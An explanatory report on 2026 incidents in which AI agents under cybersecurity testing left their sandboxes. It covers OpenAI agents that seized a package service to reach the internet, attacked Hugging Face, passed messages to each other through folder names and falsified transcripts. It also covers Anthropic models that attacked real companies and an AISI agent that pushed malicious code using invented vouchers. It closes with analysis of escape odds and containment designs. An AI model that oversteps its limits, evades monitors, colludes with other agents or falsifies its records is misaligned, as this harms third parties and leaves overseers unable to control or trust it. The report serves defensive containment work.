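OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a larger margin. The first three rows of this table are OpenAI's launch figures, as reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The next four come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, and the last comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

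| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench with newer V8 flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy network | No runs completed | 11 runs completed |

The perfect score on ExploitBench probably overstates the model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about these old flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and both models scored far lower on it. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so training data may not explain the whole difference. During this second test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit chain,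 according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in the browser and built a complete attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain root access from an ordinary user account. OpenAI does not name either product. It also does not report the number of attempts, so the results don't show how reliably Astra can carry out these attacks.

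FrontierCyber provides some of the missing examples of models failing. Its targets are real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra improved at every difficulty level except the hardest, where neither model solved any challenges. Most medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute designed without a deliberate way in. The Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on this network, with their safeguards against hacking turned off. The newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but that no security team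 was defending the network and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is better evidence of what an agent could do after an escape, or if its sandbox had access to a company's network, than of its ability to escape.

In all these tests, the researchers asked the model to attack something, but OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack a target they had not been assigned. It gave them very hard exploit-writing tasks, with an attack on the surrounding security systems available as a tempting shortcut. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

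## Incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped their test environment through previously unknown flaws and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have since reported that agents under test acted against real people or companies. Most of the other agents already had an open internet connection.

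### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in containers with no direct connection to the internet. It called the environment "highly isolated" because the agents could use the network only to install software packages. They got these through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted and that fetched packages from outside. The isolation therefore depended on Artifactory as well as the containers. An agent that could make Artifactory fetch something else would have internet access without leaving its container.

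According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents were already trying this in May, during ordinary training. One agent had a spreadsheet task that needed online files it could not open, so it tried to reach them through the package service. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded.

In late June, agents taking the exploit-writing test ExploitGym used a new flaw to gain administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the service fail. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it without the shared login that the agents had abused, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service.

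On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine running their containers. OpenAI does not explain how. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it, so it used another unknown flaw in the package service. Leaving its container probably helped it little, since other agents had been online since the day before, apparently without leaving theirs.

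Once online, the agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. They combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. One agent then gained root access to the machine hosting a worker through a privileged workload, much as the North Korean group had used a privileged pod. Within 13 hours of first running code in a single pod, the agents had administrator rights or control of host machines in several clusters.

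They used a container at Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack. One of Modal's customers had left the container open to anyone on the internet. Modal says its own isolation held.

### The container and the hypervisor

OpenAI's list of events records one container escape on its own systems. On 19 July, agents inside a container that ran the package service noticed that the host's Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw (an n-day). They adapted an exploit for it and became root on the host. An up-to-date kernel would have stopped that exploit.

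OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert almost four hours before the escape, and responders began stopping the tests more than an hour and a half after the agents got out. The same day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI reports no escape from a virtual machine. Two agents had root access in a guest, but OpenAI does not say whether either tried to attack the hypervisor. They had little reason to, because the package service already gave them internet access. The incident is good evidence against relying on a container alone, but almost no evidence of how well hypervisors resist attack.

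OpenAI then chose the stronger boundary, requiring a microVM for every workload in that research environment from 20 July. It also blocked all outbound traffic at first and later removed the package service.

### METR's review of the attack

OpenAI opened its records to two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

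OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. This isolation failed without any software flaw, because all the agents shared one package service and could see traces of each other's activity. They left messages in folder names, which required only the permissions they needed to install packages. This worked much like a covert channel, but was far faster than one built on processor timing.

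Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their work. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they got them. As far as the reviewers know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the answers would have passed.

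The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

The review is weaker evidence about isolation than about the agents' behaviour. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the training incidents in May and the container escape on 19 July. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the public account of how the container failed comes from OpenAI alone. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

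### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, involving six runs. All three took place in or through test environments from Irregular, the testing company. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude then broke into three organisations' systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

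The models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It recognised that the system was real but carried on, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in about an hour. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
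- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of the three incidents dates from April. Anthropic found them all on 24 July, the day after its review began. It had reached two organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence and acting recklessly. It acknowledged relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A further search of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside systems, although models had exploited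 various misconfigurations.

Anthropic now uses a monitor that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run, and has moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation. It asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is closed, and to have the model try to escape under supervision. Prompts should also forbid internet use instead of stating that there is no internet access.

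Several other cases involved Irregular. A misconfiguration in one of its environments let OpenAI's models attack a real website, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a similar case had occurred, and Irregular said that it involved no sandbox escape, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular test in May, and stopped each time it identified the company as real. The cases at these four AI companies may come from only a few mistakes at one supplier.

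### Internet access by design

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but thinks only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

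AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, but no agent tried to break out of one or attack AISI's own systems, so the incident did not test the virtual machines' isolation.

AISI's monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and could not stop an agent in the middle of an action. AISI is now adding monitors that can interrupt agents mid-action and finer controls on what agents may access.

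### An earlier case and a comparison

OpenAI had described a milder incident in September 2024, in the safety document for its o1 model. A bug had stopped the target of a hacking test from starting. While looking for the cause, o1 found that a Docker engine on the test's virtual machine accepted requests over the network. It used the engine to start a new copy of the target and read the answer. OpenAI reported no escape from the virtual machine.

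| Case | Intended boundary | Point of failure | New flaw? | Who noticed, and when | What the operator changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Container | Docker engine open to the agent | No | OpenAI, delay not published | Not published |
| OpenAI, internet access, July 2026 | Network limited to package downloads | Package service | Yes | Hugging Face, within five days of the break-in; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 12 days after agents got online | Removed the service, restricted outgoing traffic |
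| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | Container around the package service | Shared Linux kernel | No | OpenAI, the same day | Required microVMs, rebuilt the cluster |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | No internet access | Connection left open | No | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | Checks before tests, monitor that blocks actions |
| AISI, July 2026 | Virtual machine, with internet allowed | No isolation failure; agents misused the internet | No | AISI, after three days | Finer network controls, live monitoring |

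The agents' most consequential routes out were network connections and shared services. A stronger virtual machine would not have closed the open connection in Anthropic's tests or stopped OpenAI's agents from misusing a service they were allowed to contact.

### Cases outside hacking tests

In the best-documented cases, people had told the models to attack something and removed some of their safeguards. OpenAI later found that its agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. That result doesn't show how well a boundary would hold if an agent did try to cross it.

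*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the Australian government's account of an OpenAI agent that accessed non-public files on a health statistics site. The agent was doing a health research task in June, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). Willison describes agents on a web research task that spent weeks exchanging messages through public wikis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the activity on one of them, a German wiki. The web research agents already had some access to the web, so what failed was a limit on how they used it, not a container or virtual machine.

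None of these cases shows how often agents escape. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs and AISI in ten of 122, but AISI had given its agents internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained it. Even a low rate can still lead to incidents when a company runs a test many thousands of times. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and one of them set up the main message board, which more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

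The total number of incidents is unknown. In August, US congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI how many times its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet from training or test environments. In a follow-up letter, he wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but declined to describe or count it.

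## Whether the record of human attackers applies to AI agents

An AI agent in a sandbox faces the same software as a human attacker. A flaw in KVM works the same way whoever triggers it, and an exposed Docker socket gives the same power to any program that can write to it. Agents have also used familiar routes so far. OpenAI's agents escaped from one container through a publicly known kernel flaw, and reached a host at Hugging Face through a privileged workload. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no flaw among them that an elite human researcher could not have found.

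The record is therefore a good guide to which boundaries have flaws and of what kind, but it is less useful for estimating how often an agent would get out, because that also depends on where the attacker starts, what resources each attempt takes and who is watching.

### Advantages an agent has over human attackers

Most human attackers first have to get their code running on a machine. An agent's operator gives it a command line, so, as Marchand and colleagues point out, the only question is whether it can escape the sandbox. Contestants who attack containers and hypervisors also start with code running inside, so contest results are a closer match for an agent than counts of real attacks, which mostly concern getting in.

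An agent can also search places that a person would skip. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The model found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash the machine over a network. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

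Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker, while those that block a step outright will remain useful. They include kernel address randomization in the second group. That example is debatable, because Mythos Preview got past it several times by using another flaw to learn the addresses.

Human attackers also have reasons to hold back. They may lose an exploit worth $250,000 the first time a defender notices it, and criminals risk prison. They save their best exploits for valuable targets, which may be one reason known attacks include so few hypervisor escapes. An agent can't go to prison, and it has no reason to save an exploit unless it has plans beyond its current task. But it may still try to avoid detection. In AISI's tests, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

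Finally, copies of an agent can help one another, whereas rival hackers usually keep their exploits to themselves. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned on a message board. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping in any one run. The chance that it fails is 0.9999, and the chance that it fails in every one of *n* independent runs is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one escape:

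| Independent runs | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape, 10,000 runs will produce one escape on average. The chance of at least one is only 63 percent, because some sets of 10,000 runs would contain two or more escapes and others none. Many of the container escape attempts by Marchand and colleagues cost a dollar each, and at that price 10,000 runs would cost $10,000. The agent doesn't have to pay for them, because the operator starts the runs for other purposes.

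The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration. Nobody has published a measured escape rate for an up-to-date, well-configured sandbox. An operator who sees no escape in 1,000 independent runs can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an escape.

Real runs, though, usually share the same sandbox software, settings and model, so they are not independent. If the sandbox has no flaw that the model can exploit, no run escapes. Suppose one sandbox design in 100 has a flaw that the model exploits in one run out of 100, and the other 99 have none. Averaged over all the designs, the chance of escape per run is still 1 in 10,000. But 10,000 runs in a single design have only about a 1 percent chance of producing any escape, because that is the chance that the design has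 the flaw. If it does, about 100 of the runs will escape.

Shared conditions therefore make a first escape less likely, but once one has happened, more are likely. The operator also loses some of this protection with every change, because a software update may introduce a flaw and a new model may be able to exploit an old one. If an operator used 100 designs, each with the same 1 percent risk, and ran each one thousands of times, the chance of at least one escape would again be 63 percent.

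An escape is more likely if agents can share what they learn. Suppose an escape takes two steps, and an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of working out each. A single agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, and 300 separate runs have about a 3 percent chance of producing an escape. If the first agent to complete step one leaves its method for later agents, 300 runs in sequence have about an 80 percent chance. Isolating agents from one another may therefore matter as much as isolating them from the host.

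Stopping all runs after a failed escape attempt lowers the chance that an agent ever escapes. Suppose each run is ten times as likely to trigger an alarm that ends all testing as it is to escape. The chance of an escape before the first alarm is then at most about 9 percent, however many runs the operator had planned. This works only if people act on the alarm. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm.

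The 63 percent figure is probably too high for a single, unchanging sandbox with no contact between runs, but it may be far too low for agents that can pass on partial results for weeks.

### Advantages the operator has

A cloud company has to support whatever its customers want to run, but the operator of an AI agent can choose the software, install every patch before a run and remove features the agent does not need. For example, two of the three KVM escapes published in the summer of 2026 required nested virtualization, which few agents need. A list of KVM flaws therefore overstates the risk to an operator who has turned such features off.

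*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) shows how strictly an operator can limit outgoing network traffic. The researchers tested agents that try to copy themselves to other machines, and ran them in KVM virtual machines. Several times, an agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, which confirmed the researchers' view that they could not rely on any protection inside the guest as a boundary. They enforced all restrictions from the host, which blocked outgoing traffic by default. The agents could still install software, but only from packages downloaded in advance. An agent that took over a service with only stored files and no network connection of its own would gain much less than OpenAI's agents gained from the service they took over.

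The operator can also see what an agent does and, unlike with a human intruder, switch it off. In most agent systems, the model runs on separate servers and sends its commands to the sandbox. Stopping the model therefore stops the attack, even after an escape, unless the agent has left programs running or gained access to another model.

People alone are too slow to use this advantage. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July attack. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) calculates that reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 147 hours, longer than the attack lasted. An automatic monitor could keep up, but *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was still developing what it called "automated shutdown capabilities".

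Exploit developers normally practise on their own copy of the target. The makers of the VMware toolkit had to record memory positions for each version of ESXi, and their victims would have noticed if they had found these by trial and error on the victims' machines. An agent may have to make its first attempt on the machine it is running on, where a mistake can crash it. In the longer runs that Marchand and colleagues tested, crashes came at a median of 11 percent of the way through the attempt. Each crash would have warned anyone monitoring the machine, usually with most of the run still to go.

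But an agent can sometimes practise too. If its sandbox contains a copy of the kernel and lets it run an emulator, the agent can test an exploit in the emulator first. It also gets more attempts if the operator automatically restarts crashed containers. And an exploit that works the same way every time, like Dirty Frag, needs little practice.

### Harm without an escape

An agent is useful only if information can pass in and out of its sandbox. A coding agent, for example, may need to download packages and read a company's code, and it hands back software that people will run elsewhere. An agent can do harm through any of these channels even if the isolation works perfectly.

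Some of this harm depends on a flaw in a permitted service, such as OpenAI's package service. GitLab (2026) notes that the same weakness exists in any system that runs code and lets it connect only to permitted destinations, including the build servers many software companies use.

An agent can also cause harm without exploiting a flaw. One of the agents in AISI's tests used a file-transfer service to send messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. A better hypervisor would not have prevented this, because the agent used a connection that AISI had opened for it.

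Giving an agent tools creates more such channels. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox no longer protects completely once an agent can use helper tools that run outside the sandbox or communicate without a filter. For instance, if an agent in a virtual machine can use a company's email system, it can send a fraudulent invoice without attacking anything.

Operators can narrow the channels. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) mentions limiting an AI system's output to a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone reads them. Ten such answers can convey at most 1,024 different messages, far too few to smuggle out a program. But a system limited in this way can't write software or hold a conversation. Somebody has to check the output of an agent that does those things, and isolation software can't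 do that checking.

Babcock and colleagues point out that an agent on a completely disconnected machine could still tamper with its tests, its monitoring or the hardware.

### Whether defenders can fix the flaws first

The software around an agent also changes, and defenders now use AI to find its flaws. The most detailed figures are for Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. Mozilla doesn't test whether each bug is exploitable, so some of the 180 may not be usable in an attack.

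Several of the dozen reports Mozilla published describe ways to escape the browser's sandbox. Fuzzing rarely finds such flaws, but Mozilla says AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

An earlier change to Firefox's design may have protected it more than many of these fixes. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering objects that the browser's privileged process relied on. Mozilla then made those objects unchangeable by default, which blocked every attack of this kind. When its developers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw models try such attacks many times and fail.

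Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, has said that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", The Next Web reports. More have been found since. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that the release of 27 October fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high, and that at least three of the 167 could help an attacker get around the sandbox. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

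The drop from April's figures to October's doesn't show that flaws in Firefox are running out, because Firefox has released updates more often since September and each one covers less time (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Mozilla has also begun to give every memory flaw it finds its own advisory instead of grouping them. Braun and Kerschbaumer caution against judging security by CVE counts.

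Published fixes also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3, an AI model anyone can download, attacked six consecutive Firefox releases from September and October. The model studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and built web pages that could read a file on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of spending on the project as a whole. The fastest took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, which still leaves an attacker several days.

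In the same experiment, GLM 5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the protections in the most recent Firefox versions. Mozilla has since fixed that flaw, which should make similar attacks harder. Attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although Ament and colleagues warn that a better model or better instructions might succeed.

Software makers with early access to the best models have a head start over most attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two recent downloadable models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

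An AI company testing a new model in a sandbox may have no such head start, because the model may be better at finding flaws than any model the sandbox's developers have used. One of the models in OpenAI's July incident was unreleased. A company can have the new model search the sandbox software for flaws before relying on the sandbox, but it then needs somewhere safe to run the search.

Firefox is also unusually well staffed for this work, with more than 100 people contributing code to the fixes. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Carlini and colleagues reported that fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws had been fully fixed by then, partly because people had to check the reports before sending them out. They expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because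 defenders can fix bugs before releasing new code, but they think the transition may be rough.

### How much different people expect of isolation

Marchand and colleagues think isolation is worth strengthening even though it can fail. They recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default, and cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it. Even imperfect layers help, because the agent needs another flaw to get through a second boundary, and every extra step gives the operator another chance to notice. Layering helps least where the layers share a flaw, or where one permitted service lets the agent bypass all of them.

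Others think well-built isolation can contain present agents. *Containment Verification* (2026) argues that a mathematical proof about the layer between an AI system and the outside world holds whatever the system's goals are, so an operator with such a proof would not need to know whether the model was misaligned. The paper notes that developers audit today's sandboxes, including Docker and Firecracker, but do not formally verify them.

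*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that assumes the agent has already taken over its own virtual machine, including the kernel. The agent can reach files or the network only through a second virtual machine, which checks each request against the user's rules, holds the passwords and keeps the log. The processor protects the memory of both machines, even from the host. In a prototype, the design cut network throughput by half or more but had a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

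A strong argument for Airlock is that it removes the host's large kernel and device code from the agent's path. Its security still depends on the processor, its firmware and the software in the second machine having no exploitable flaws, and no attackers have tested Airlock in public. Abdollahi and colleagues also do not guarantee protection against misuse of permitted services.

The known incidents partly support this position. Abdollahi and colleagues write that agents have escaped from virtual machines as well as containers, but OpenAI's account of its July incident includes no such escape. Most of the failures in 2026 involved open connections, exposed services or an unpatched kernel, all of which an operator can fix.

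Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the researchers who reviewed the OpenAI incident, doubts that such fixes will be enough for long. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and may still be inclined to escape. Cotra wants common standards for AI companies and research into training models that aren't inclined to cheat on tests.

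Babcock and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in 2017, about systems smarter than people. Every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years, and new flaws kept appearing often enough to suggest that many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix every flaw easy enough for a human to find, but they saw no reason to think that any of these products could hold a smarter-than-human system, or ever would.

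Babcock and colleagues still recommended containment for testing AI systems while researchers worked on making them safe without it. They distinguished three levels by cost. Light containment is cheap and convenient, and includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which make up most of what companies now use to contain agents. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as specialized hardware or constant outside supervision. Heavy containment should withstand a superintelligent system, but they expected competing developers to reject it because it would slow their work.

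At every level, they advised combining different kinds of barrier, so that one flaw would not defeat them all, and adding tripwires that shut the system down if it acts suspiciously. They also hoped to keep information about the barriers from the system, because they expected researchers to control everything it learned. That hope now looks unrealistic, because developers train models on much of the public internet, including descriptions of past escapes.

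The record since 2017 supports Babcock and colleagues' observation that flaws keep turning up. It can't confirm their prediction about smarter-than-human systems, because nearly all of the record comes from people and from models that find the same kinds of flaws as people do. If Holley is right that flaws are finite, a much more capable model might find nothing left to exploit in a small, heavily searched hypervisor. Even then, the model could look for flaws in the hardware or persuade someone to let it out.
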